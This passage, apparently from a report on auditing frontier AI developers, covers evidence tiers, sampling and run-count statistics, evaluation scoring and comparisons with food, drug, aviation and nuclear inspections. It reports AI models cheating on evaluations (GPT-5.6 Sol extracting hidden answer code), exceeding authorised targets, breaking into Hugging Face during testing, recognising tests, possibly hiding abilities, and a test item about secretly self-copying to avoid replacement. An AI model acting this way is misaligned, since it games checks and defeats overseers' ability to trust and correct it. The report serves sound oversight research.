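| Procedure | Did a test finish before staff first used the model? | Access logs and test records | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Control | Was that test good enough to detect a dangerous capability? | Test design and detailed results | 6 of 12 (50%) |
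| Outcome | Did staff avoid using a dangerous model without precautions? | The auditor's own tests and records of precautions | 11 of 12 (92%) |

All four results describe the same company in the same year, and the company could truthfully report any of them. The outcome looks better than the procedure because most of the models happened to be harmless. The company was partly lucky and can't count on that next year if its models are more capable, so a good outcome can't replace a control check.

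An auditor who checked only documents could have passed Equifax, a credit reporting company that suffered a data breach in 2017. Gomez and colleagues recount that Equifax had documented its risks and its policies for handling incidents, but it did not patch known vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited them.

Gomez and colleagues also separate a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would work when staff used it as intended, and it operates effectively if it works in practice. In the example, the four weak tests are design faults and the two missing tests are operating faults. Better test methods would not fix the missing tests, which need a remedy such as a technical block on access to untested models.

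More thorough checks take longer. An auditor can do a document check in minutes, but Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days in their illustrative audit plan for examining a company's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities.

### Checking 4 models instead of 12

An auditor with little time may check only a sample. Suppose 2 of the 12 models are untested, and the auditor repeats the procedure check on 4 models drawn at random. The auditor finds no failures if both untested models are among the 8 left out, which has a probability of 8/12 × 7/11, or about 42 per cent.

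| Untested models in the sample | Chance | Result the auditor records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| One | 48% | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Both | 9% | 2 of 4 (50%) |

A sample of four cannot produce the true figure of 83 per cent. The auditor would have to check eight models to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. With only 12 models, it makes sense to check them all. Sampling is better suited to large populations, such as thousands of user reports.

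The auditor could also pick the four most capable models. This would certainly catch the most serious failure, which a random sample of four has only a one in three chance of including. However, the auditor would learn little about the other eight models, so they should not present the result as a compliance rate. Whatever the method, the company shouldn't choose the sample, because it could offer four models that it had tested on time.

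### Options for a first compliance review

Homewood and colleagues turn these choices into a set of options for companies that want an outsider to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. They call this check a "compliance review" rather than an audit because it is voluntary and usually less formal. Miles Brundage and Noemi Dreksler worked on both this paper and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so where the two papers agree, they are not fully independent.

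| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Assessment | Grade the promises as written | A light control framework | A detailed control framework |
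| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share details privately |
| Response to failures | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A control framework is a list of concrete measures that support a promise. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.) They list five measures, including naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The company puts the measures in place before the review, and the reviewer then tests a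 random selection.

This is more precise than grading a broad promise and easier for staff to follow. But a company could carry out all five measures and still have an inaccurate safety case, because people can hold a meeting without noticing the error. The company, or a firm it hires, also designs the measures, so the company has the same incentive to choose easy ones as to write a vague framework.

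Homewood and colleagues also consider grading how mature a company's processes are, on a five-level scale from "reactive" to "optimized". The developer in the example has a written testing process but applies it inconsistently, so it might reach level two, "repeatable". The usual target is level three. A company could use such a scale to plan improvements, but Homewood and colleagues think it is probably more than a compliance review needs, since the review has to define only the level that counts as compliance.

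A reviewer would give a very different account of the 12 models under each of the three options. Under the minimalist option, the reviewer would see the framework and the board minutes but not the test reports, and so would probably never learn that two tests were missing. The more ambitious option gives the reviewer internal reports and approval emails, which should be enough to find that 10 of the 12 models had been tested. Only the comprehensive option gives the reviewer the technical evidence needed to repeat the tests and find that some were weak.

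The choices also have to fit together. Homewood and colleagues warn that a control framework may be inappropriate if the reviewer has only structural evidence, which is usually too general to show whether the measures are in place.

They believe that leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious option for a first review. The minimalist option would give both sides some practice, but outsiders would gain very little because the company can choose a favourable moment and publish only the fact that a review took place, which customers could easily mistake for a pass. The more ambitious option is a much better starting point because the public at least learns the overall result.

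Even under the comprehensive option, the company can withhold sources it considers too sensitive, and it decides in advance which areas are "key". An annual review also gives staff time to prepare. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may temporarily change their behaviour around a scheduled review, so an auditor should look at records from the whole year as well as current practice.

### A data protection checklist

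The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned a much longer checklist from an outside expert. The resulting *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) does not necessarily reflect the board's position. It is mainly meant for systems that make decisions about people, such as hiring tools and fraud detectors, and most of its questions are tied to articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

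The inspector starts with a list of documents and marks each as available, not available or not applicable, with a link or a justification. The inspector then answers well over a hundred questions. Many are document checks, such as whether the developer has documented its data sources or defined a testing strategy. The developer in the example would get a "yes" for its testing strategy despite the two missing tests. Other questions require judgement, such as whether the chosen model is "appropriate in terms of simplicity and intelligibility". Galdon Clavell doesn't set a numerical pass mark or weight the questions, so two inspectors could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether the system passed.

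In the more detailed part on bias, the inspector compares a system's results for different groups of people, using measures such as the risk difference and the risk ratio. If a hiring tool rejects 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men, the risk difference is 10 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5. This is an outcome check, and any competent auditor with the same data would get the same numbers. The auditor still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

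Galdon Clavell also recommends an optional "adversarial audit" for high-risk systems. The auditor gathers data without relying on the developer, for example by interviewing users or creating fake profiles, partly to verify that the developer's information was complete and accurate. An auditor of a frontier developer also needs to verify the company's list of its models, but can't use fake profiles to do so because outsiders have no access to internal models.

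### Starting from risks instead of promises

Gomez and colleagues propose that each frontier developer set up an internal audit team to examine its controls and report to its board. This would not be a third-party audit, though the company could hire outside specialists for part of the work. An outside auditor could still use the same method to choose what to check.

The method begins with risks. The auditors list what could go wrong, score each risk by likelihood and impact, and trace the steps by which it could lead to harm. They then mark the points at which the company could interrupt those steps. For a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing a model, Gomez and colleagues identify five such points:

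- tests of the model's cyber capabilities;
- filters that block harmful outputs;
- monitoring after release;
- the response to incidents;
- the decision to release the model.

Each control becomes a candidate for an audit, whether or not the company has promised anything about it. An auditor who works only from the company's safety framework could miss a control that the framework never mentions. But a company can more easily dispute a finding if it broke no promise. An outside auditor would therefore do well to use both approaches and to state for each item whether the criterion comes from the company or the auditor.

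Gomez and colleagues also pair each kind of evidence with a specific test. An auditor with the safety framework looks for a case where the framework stopped or changed a decision. The auditor can use board minutes to check whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, and the model weights to verify that the company released the version it had tested.

The test of model versions shows a gap in the 12-model example. The auditor assumed that each report described the model that staff later used, but the company might have trained the model further in between. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an identical model can become riskier if the company gives it new tools or relaxes a filter. The auditor should therefore compare the settings as well.

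### The box-ticking objection

Critics worry that checklists lead people to tick boxes without thinking about safety. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) note that checklists have a proven record of improving safety and design in aerospace, but warn that engineers working on complex software may apply them blindly and overlook how different concerns interact. They recommend avoiding yes/no questions, asking staff to describe how they assess risks, and relating the checklist to real failures. They were writing about audits by a company's own employees, but the danger is probably greater for outside auditors, who know less about what a "yes" is based on.

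In the example, an auditor might ask, "Do you test every new model before staff use it?" A manager who knows the policy will say yes. If the auditor instead asks an engineer to explain how the last three models reached their users, the engineer may mention that the research team grants early access when a deadline is close. That practice could explain both missing tests, and it suggests that the company will miss more.

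Open questions make companies harder to compare, though, because two auditors can hear the same explanation and record different results. The auditor can avoid this by using open questions to discover what needs checking and closed ones to record the result. The most informative procedure check in the example was a yes/no question about each of the 12 models: did the test finish before staff first used the model? A checklist becomes superficial mainly because the auditor looks only at documents, and less because of the yes/no format.

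The advice about real failures is harder to fault. Raji and colleagues recommend failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team works out in advance how a design could fail and what would follow. Auditors can also draw checklist items from past incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, so a promise to test models before staff use them would not have prevented the breach. An auditor who checked only that promise would have credited the company for running the test. After the breach, an auditor could add an item on whether a model under test can reach outside systems, and check it by trying to connect to one from inside the test environment.

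No checklist will anticipate every failure, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they go, and they value loosely structured attempts to break a system's safeguards. They warn that a narrow scope lets companies meet their commitments "in form but not in substance". Widening the inquiry is in some tension with their advice to fix the questions beforehand. An auditor can reconcile the two by reporting the results of planned tests separately from anything discovered along the way.

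## Which model evaluation results can an auditor verify?

A developer might report that its new AI agent, a model that can use tools and act with little supervision, exceeds its instructions in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. An auditor can verify this result if the developer has fixed and recorded seven things:

- the tasks the agent attempted;
- the exact version of the model;
- the test set-up, meaning the agent's instructions, tools and memory;
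- the scoring rule, which defines a failure;
- the threshold, and whether the measured rate or the upper end of its margin of error must stay below it;
- the number of runs;
- the records, including a full transcript of every run.

Two auditors who have all seven items can review the same transcripts and should count the same failures. If an item is missing, each auditor has to make their own assumption about it. Without a scoring rule, for instance, one auditor might count an attempted break-in that a filter stopped, while the other might count only successful break-ins.

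### Which tasks, and which model?

Small changes to the tasks can change a result substantially. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, but it rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven tasks it had identified as problematic. METR had looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures, which biases the higher figure upwards, but an auditor could defend either figure.

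The tasks also have to stay secret, or a developer could train its model on the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a series of puzzle tests for AI, warns that even a set of unpublished tasks is at some risk of exposure, because the organisers have run them on commercial models through the companies' own systems.

Model versions are hard to verify because one name can cover several models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none published information that would let an outsider confirm that the model customers now use is the one described in the company's safety documents. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved customers through several underlying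 models.

Abraham and Bucknall used only public information. An auditor with the company's release logs could probably make the connection, but may have little time to do so. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it had been testing was final. The next day, OpenAI said a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat the tests. METR repeated them and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to re-run failed tests.

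### How many runs does "fewer than 1 per cent" need?

If a model fails in exactly 1 per cent of cases, the probability that it completes n runs without a failure is 0.99ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be below 5 per cent, so that a model at the limit would rarely pass by luck. The probability is just above 5 per cent after 298 runs and 4.95 per cent after 299, so the auditor needs 299 runs without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. For any other limit p, the auditor needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs without a failure.

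| Claim: the model fails in fewer than | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A 95 per cent confidence level means that a model that fails in 1 per cent of cases or more would pass the test less than one time in 20. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that this particular model fails in less than 1 per cent of cases.

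A single failure in 299 runs leaves the claim unproven but doesn't refute it. A model that fails in 0.5 per cent of cases satisfies the claim but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure can plan 473 runs from the start, but should not respond to a failure by adding runs until the result improves.

Two auditors who each repeat the test can also get different results by chance. If the model's true failure rate is 0.1 per cent and each auditor does 299 runs, there is a 38 per cent chance that one sees no failures and the other sees at least one. The second auditor should therefore begin with the first one's transcripts and treat any new runs as additional evidence.

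A reader needs to know the number of runs to interpret a score of zero failures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" in a test informed by the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had done so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards. Zero failures in 20 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent, and zero in 100 runs with a rate of up to 3 per cent.

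### What 299 clean runs leave open

The calculation assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer misses half of them, 299 clean runs rule out only failure rates of 2 per cent or more.

It also assumes that the runs are independent. An auditor who writes 30 scenarios and rewords each about ten times has 299 prompts, but if the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the test has only 30 independent results and can't rule out a failure rate of 9.5 per cent. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-checked coding agents' solutions under stricter conditions and found no rejections. For one group of solutions, the upper limit on the rejection rate was 4.95 per cent if every solution was independent. If only the 25 tasks behind them were independent, up to 11.29 per cent of tasks could have had a rejection.

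One run per prompt is not always enough. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers gave models each prompt 100 times. Even with the randomness setting at zero, about 5.5 per cent of responses were failures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, matched the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt only 92.5 per cent of the time. The checklist item should therefore specify how many different prompts to use and how many times to repeat each one.

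The hardest assumption to justify is that the prompts represent real use. An auditor's 299 prompts are not a random sample of what customers will ask. They may be far more hostile than ordinary requests, so the test would overstate the failure rate, or they may lack a trick that attackers discover after release. The developer may also have adjusted the model to pass, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions for systems that must complete a test without any failures. An auditor can verify that the model fails in fewer than 1 per cent of responses to prompts like those tested, but extending that rate to all use requires further evidence about how people use the model. Drawing prompts at random from customer logs would help with measuring ordinary failures, though very few of those prompts would involve a serious attack.

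A test can have too few prompts to provide much evidence about rare dangers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should shift an auditor's belief from a given failure rate towards half that rate. If the two rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 cut them to a tenth. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for either. But if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts don't halve the odds.

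Kaur proposes tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. For example, a skilled team might get a harmful output from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list of prompts that draws a harmful output 0.1 per cent of the time would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. These percentages are illustrative, and an auditor would have to measure the team's real success rate, perhaps by giving it models with known weaknesses. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, so the conclusion suits her employer, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

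### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of test runs. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, and the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

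| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule has some merit. Scoring a cheating run as a failure seems fair because the model has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Leaving the runs out avoids this guess but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill that METR did not set out to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven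 working weeks.

If a company's safety framework required extra safeguards at 20 hours, whether the model needed them would depend on the scoring rule. Even under METR's standard rule, two auditors could disagree, because the estimate is below 20 hours but the upper end of the interval is above it.

The scoring rule had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers decided that 14 of these were real cheating. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Because the reviewers rejected almost half of the monitor's flags, a second auditor would need the transcripts and METR's definition of cheating to check the reviewers' decisions.

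METR considered none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is plausible, but an auditor could not verify it from the time horizon alone.

### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7 or 99.9 per cent

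ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. The score reflects how efficiently a model plays compared with people. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, well above its best score in the standard harness.

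In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. OpenAI argued that its own settings were closer to real use because ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, have them too. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since adopted a written policy of labelling the two kinds of result and reporting them separately.

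That is a sensible solution, because the standard harness is better for ranking models and OpenAI's is better for predicting what its customers will see. To test whether a model crosses a danger threshold, an auditor should look for the strongest set-up that a capable user could build, which isn't always the developer's. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex software, well below its result with METR's set-up, though the tasks were not exactly the same.

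If a score isn't labelled with the harness that produced it, readers can easily make a false comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

### METR's assurance checklist

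Even a carefully specified test can give misleading results if the developer has trained the model to hide its abilities or knows a much better way to use it. METR used its assurance checklist for GPT-5 to ask OpenAI about both possibilities. Its questions included what capabilities OpenAI expected, what pressures the model faced in training, how to get the best performance from it, and what tools and access it had. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said that it removed the checklist's specific language and some details from the public report, but that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

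Three months later, METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. The table lists the main answers, why a test could not settle them, and the records an auditor might check.

| What OpenAI stated | Why testing was not enough | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A model that hides its abilities or reasoning would also do so in the test | Training data and the rules for rewarding the model |
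| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | METR could not see all of OpenAI's results | Internal test logs and interviews |
| OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | METR could not try a technique it did not know about | Research notes and internal tools |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and people oversaw its security-critical tasks | These are facts about the company | Access logs and records of internal use |

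METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them independently, so its conclusion of low risk depends on their accuracy. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although METR says that OpenAI's review did not change any. METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An unverified assurance still has some value because the company has to consider a specific question and commit to an answer that a later audit or a whistleblower could show to be false. The next auditor can also use the answer to decide which records to request. But an assurance gives little protection against a company that is dishonest or mistaken. OpenAI could truthfully say that it knew of no contrary evidence if nobody had looked for any. An auditor should record such an answer as "stated by the company, not verified", not as a pass.

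### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well because it suspects someone is testing it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by placing four models from 2025 in a simulated AI company, where they worked as research assistants and had opportunities to sabotage safety research.

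The researchers found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3 per cent with one. The figures for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. An auditor who knows the rule for counting cases can check these rates against the transcripts. The rule matters because the software could rewind a conversation and try again, so a case might count if the model mentioned a test in any version or only in the last one. The auditor can't tell from the transcripts how often a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

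A falling rate is therefore hard to interpret, as is a drop in misbehaviour generally. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model seemed to behave much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

One response is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and used it to simulate the kinds of tasks their institute's staff had given the real product. They asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result is encouraging for tests of everyday work, but the models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use.

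Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable, because high-stakes tasks are rare in ordinary use and so look suspicious. They add that a test can still predict behaviour if models face the same tasks in real work, since they would probably suspect a test there too. This works only if the tasks are the same, and it would not catch a model that waits to misbehave until it is confident of escaping notice.

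### Questionnaires and agents

Some safety tests measure what a model says it would do rather than what it does. In one test, the model plays a babysitter who has to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Any two auditors would score the answer the same way.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how an agent based on the same model would act. One of their examples is a question about whether a model would secretly copy itself to avoid replacement. In the questionnaire, the model reads a short description of the dilemma and answers yes or no. An agent would have to notice an email about the replacement among lunch plans and company documents, and work out for itself what it could do. It could then use tools and respond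 to the results over many steps. A good answer also predicts behaviour only if the model can report accurately how it would act.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that only further experiments can settle the question. Their objection doesn't apply to a test used only to measure something narrower, such as how well a model predicts people's moral judgements. Questionnaires may still help auditors find models that give alarming answers, but an auditor should not accept a good score as evidence that an agent is safe.

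Testing the agent with tools in a realistic environment answers much of the objection. Souly and colleagues tested AI research assistants this way, but another AI model played the user and made up the tools' replies, so the assistants could not cause real effects.

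## How do AI evaluation items compare with inspection checklists in other industries?

A restaurant inspector can check whether chicken is safe to serve by using a thermometer to see if it has reached 165°F (74°C). An auditor has no such instrument for checking whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and has to test something easier to measure instead. Other AI items, such as whether staff finished a test before a release, are about as easy to check as the chicken's temperature. Inspectors in older industries also have many items they can't check with an instrument, and they often disagree about them.

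### Restaurants: 56 items

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a model food code for state and local authorities, with a standard inspection form. The form's first 29 items cover the main causes of illness and the measures that prevent it. The other 27 are "good retail practices". Town of Trumbull's *Inspection Form Reference Documents* lists ice from an approved source and proper cooling equipment among these practices.

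The FDA used records of illness to decide what belongs in the first group. FDA's *Instructions for Marking the Food Establishment Inspection Report* (2022) defines risk factors as the practices most often reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as contributing factors in outbreaks.

The inspector marks each item as in compliance, out of compliance, not observed or not applicable. Some items, such as the handwashing sinks, don't allow the last two answers, so the inspector has to mark them in or out of compliance at every visit.

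For the cooking item, inspectors must measure the temperature themselves rather than rely on what cooks or managers tell them. They should also vary the time of their visits so that they see cooking in progress. A low reading is a violation only if the employee also tries to serve the food without cooking it further.

Cooling takes too long to watch, so the inspector has to infer whether the food cooled fast enough. Cooked food must fall from 135°F to 70°F within two hours, and to 41°F within six hours total. If a manager says a dish has been cooling overnight and the inspector finds it at 50°F eight hours after closing, the dish fails.

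Other items need judgement, and the FDA gives inspectors guidance on what counts as a failure. An inspector should fail the item on clean surfaces for one visibly dirty slicer in use, but not for one dirty plate in storage. The item on a manager's supervision should be failed only for a pattern of problems, whereas a single dish below the minimum temperature is normally enough to fail the item on hot holding.

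The FDA grades the provisions behind each item as "priority", "priority foundation" or "core". The inspector counts the failures among the first 29 items and notes any repeated from the last visit. An overall score is optional, and the restaurant's risk category determines how often inspectors come. If staff fix every problem under an item during the visit, the inspector can mark it as corrected. If a sink has no soap or paper towels, for example, adding only the soap isn't enough.

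### Drug factories: observation first, classification later

FDA investigators check drug factories against regulations on good manufacturing practice. An FDA presentation lists what they routinely cover, including equipment, validation of the manufacturing process, and tests of raw materials and finished products. They have no numbered form like the one for restaurant inspections.

According to FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*, the agency uses a risk model each year to decide which factories to visit first. It can also inspect a factory because of specific information about a problem. At the end of a visit, investigators list any problems on a document called Form 483, and the company generally has 15 business days to respond. The FDA then puts the inspection into one of three classes:

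- **No action indicated:** the factory's compliance is acceptable.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** there are objectionable conditions, but the company can correct them itself.
- **Official action indicated:** the factory's compliance is unacceptable.

An FDA guide explains that the investigator proposes a class for the inspection, but another part of the agency makes the final decision. FDA's *Inspection Classification Definitions* notes that the class can change during this review. Form 483 therefore records what the investigator saw and is not a ruling that the company broke the rules.

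If a factory is put in the worst class, the FDA can refuse to approve new drugs from it, and will generally change the class only after another visit confirms the repairs. It can also send a warning letter, block imports or ask for a recall. If the company still doesn't comply, the Department of Justice can go to court to shut the factory down.

In Illinois, by contrast, the auditor who collects the evidence on an AI developer also decides whether the company has "substantially complied". An audit firm could follow the FDA by having a second team that hasn't worked with the developer's staff grade the findings.

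### Aircraft: approval before use

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of passenger aircraft before airlines can use it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar process for frontier AI. The regulator would specify the requirements line by line. The developer would plan and run an experiment to test whether the model met each one, and the regulator would check the results. A model that met every requirement would receive a document stating how the developer could deploy it.

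The FAA requires the manufacturer of an aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats to show that everyone on a full plane can reach the ground within 90 seconds. The manufacturer normally does so in a live trial, with volunteers as passengers and half of the exits out of use. If the trial fails, the FAA doesn't approve the aircraft for that number of seats.

Airlines that belong to the International Air Transport Association must also pass an audit of their operations about every two years. Outside auditors check each airline against hundreds of standards, and the airline must correct every departure from a mandatory standard before it can register or renew. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits governments. It uses a long list of "protocol questions" about how well each country supervises its aviation industry, and marks each answer as satisfactory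 or not.

### Nuclear plants: resident inspectors and four colours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and specialists from its regional offices also visit. The NRC's *ROP Framework* describes the Reactor Oversight Process, which covers seven areas, including accident prevention, emergency preparedness and security.

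Nuclear plant operators report a set of performance indicators to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every three months, and the NRC describes 16 of them publicly. One is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. A reactor with two such shutdowns in 6,000 hours would score 2 × 7,000 / 6,000, or about 2.3. The NRC compares the result with fixed thresholds, and inspectors check that the operator reported it accurately.

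For subjects that the indicators don't fully cover, inspectors follow written procedures and examine a set number of samples. The fire protection procedure, for example, required 16 to 24 samples. NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed reducing that to 12 to 20, as part of a plan to cut routine inspection at a typical site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

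The commissioners approved the plan with changes in March 2026. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) schedules the main engineering inspection every three years instead of every year, but keeps a team inspection that staff had wanted to merge into other work, so the final total may differ from 1,245 hours.

The NRC gives each finding a colour:

- **Green:** very low safety significance.
- **White:** low to moderate significance.
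- **Yellow:** substantial significance.
- **Red:** high significance.

Inspectors first rate as green the findings that clearly add little risk. Risk specialists may then help analyse the rest. The operator corrects a green finding through its own programme, usually without formal enforcement. Worse results bring stronger responses, on five levels that range from extra inspections to an order or the suspension of the plant's licence. The NRC reserves most fines for conduct such as punishing whistleblowers or deliberately misreporting information.

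An AI auditor could easily copy the NRC's colour ratings, but not the analysis behind them. NRC staff have models that estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of damage to the reactor core, but nobody has an accepted model of how much a missing test raises the chance of an AI catastrophe. An auditor can still call the missing test "high severity", but that rating would be an expert opinion.

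### Six items compared

The table compares one item from each industry with two AI items. The ratings for repeatability and link to harm are rough judgements.

| Item | Criterion | Instrument | Tolerance | Repeatability | Link to harm | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Food:** cooked chicken | 165°F inside | Thermometer | None below the limit | High | Strong, from outbreak reports | A recorded violation |
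| **Drugs:** raw materials | Ingredients meet their specification | Laboratory tests and their records | Varies by ingredient | High for the test, lower for judging the testing programme | Strong, from past poisonings | An entry on Form 483, and official action if serious |
| **Aviation:** evacuation | Everyone out within 90 seconds | Live trial and a clock | None above the limit | Moderate, because volunteers vary | Strong, from fires after crashes | No approval for that number of seats |
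| **Nuclear:** unplanned shutdowns | Rate per 7,000 hours | Plant records | Thresholds between the colours | High | Good, because shutdowns can put stress on safety systems | More inspection |
| **AI:** testing before use | Test finished before staff got access | Test records and access logs | None, if the company promised to test every model | High | Indirect, because the test may be poor | Up to $1 million for a first violation in Illinois |
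| **AI:** help with a weapon | The company's own danger threshold | Questions or harmless substitute tasks | Disputed | Depends on the test | Little outcome data | Usually more safeguards, under the company's own rules |

The weapon item has several weaknesses. An evaluator can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so the test has to use a proxy, which might be asking the model questions about laboratory work or measuring whether it helps beginners carry out a harmless procedure. Two evaluators could agree that a model answered 70 per cent of the laboratory questions correctly and still disagree about whether that amounts to "substantial help" with a weapon.

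The chicken item doesn't have this problem, because investigators have traced many outbreaks to undercooked food. To set the AI threshold the same way, evaluators would need to know how often people with access to models of different strengths succeeded in causing harm. Fortunately, few such cases exist, but this means experts have to set the threshold by judgement.

A repeatable test can also measure the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937. The company's laboratory had approved its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Any competent chemist could probably have repeated those checks, but none of the checks covered toxicity, and the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people. AI auditors run a similar risk if they prefer items that are easy to verify, such as whether a report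 is dated, to items that concern the danger itself.

### How much do inspectors disagree?

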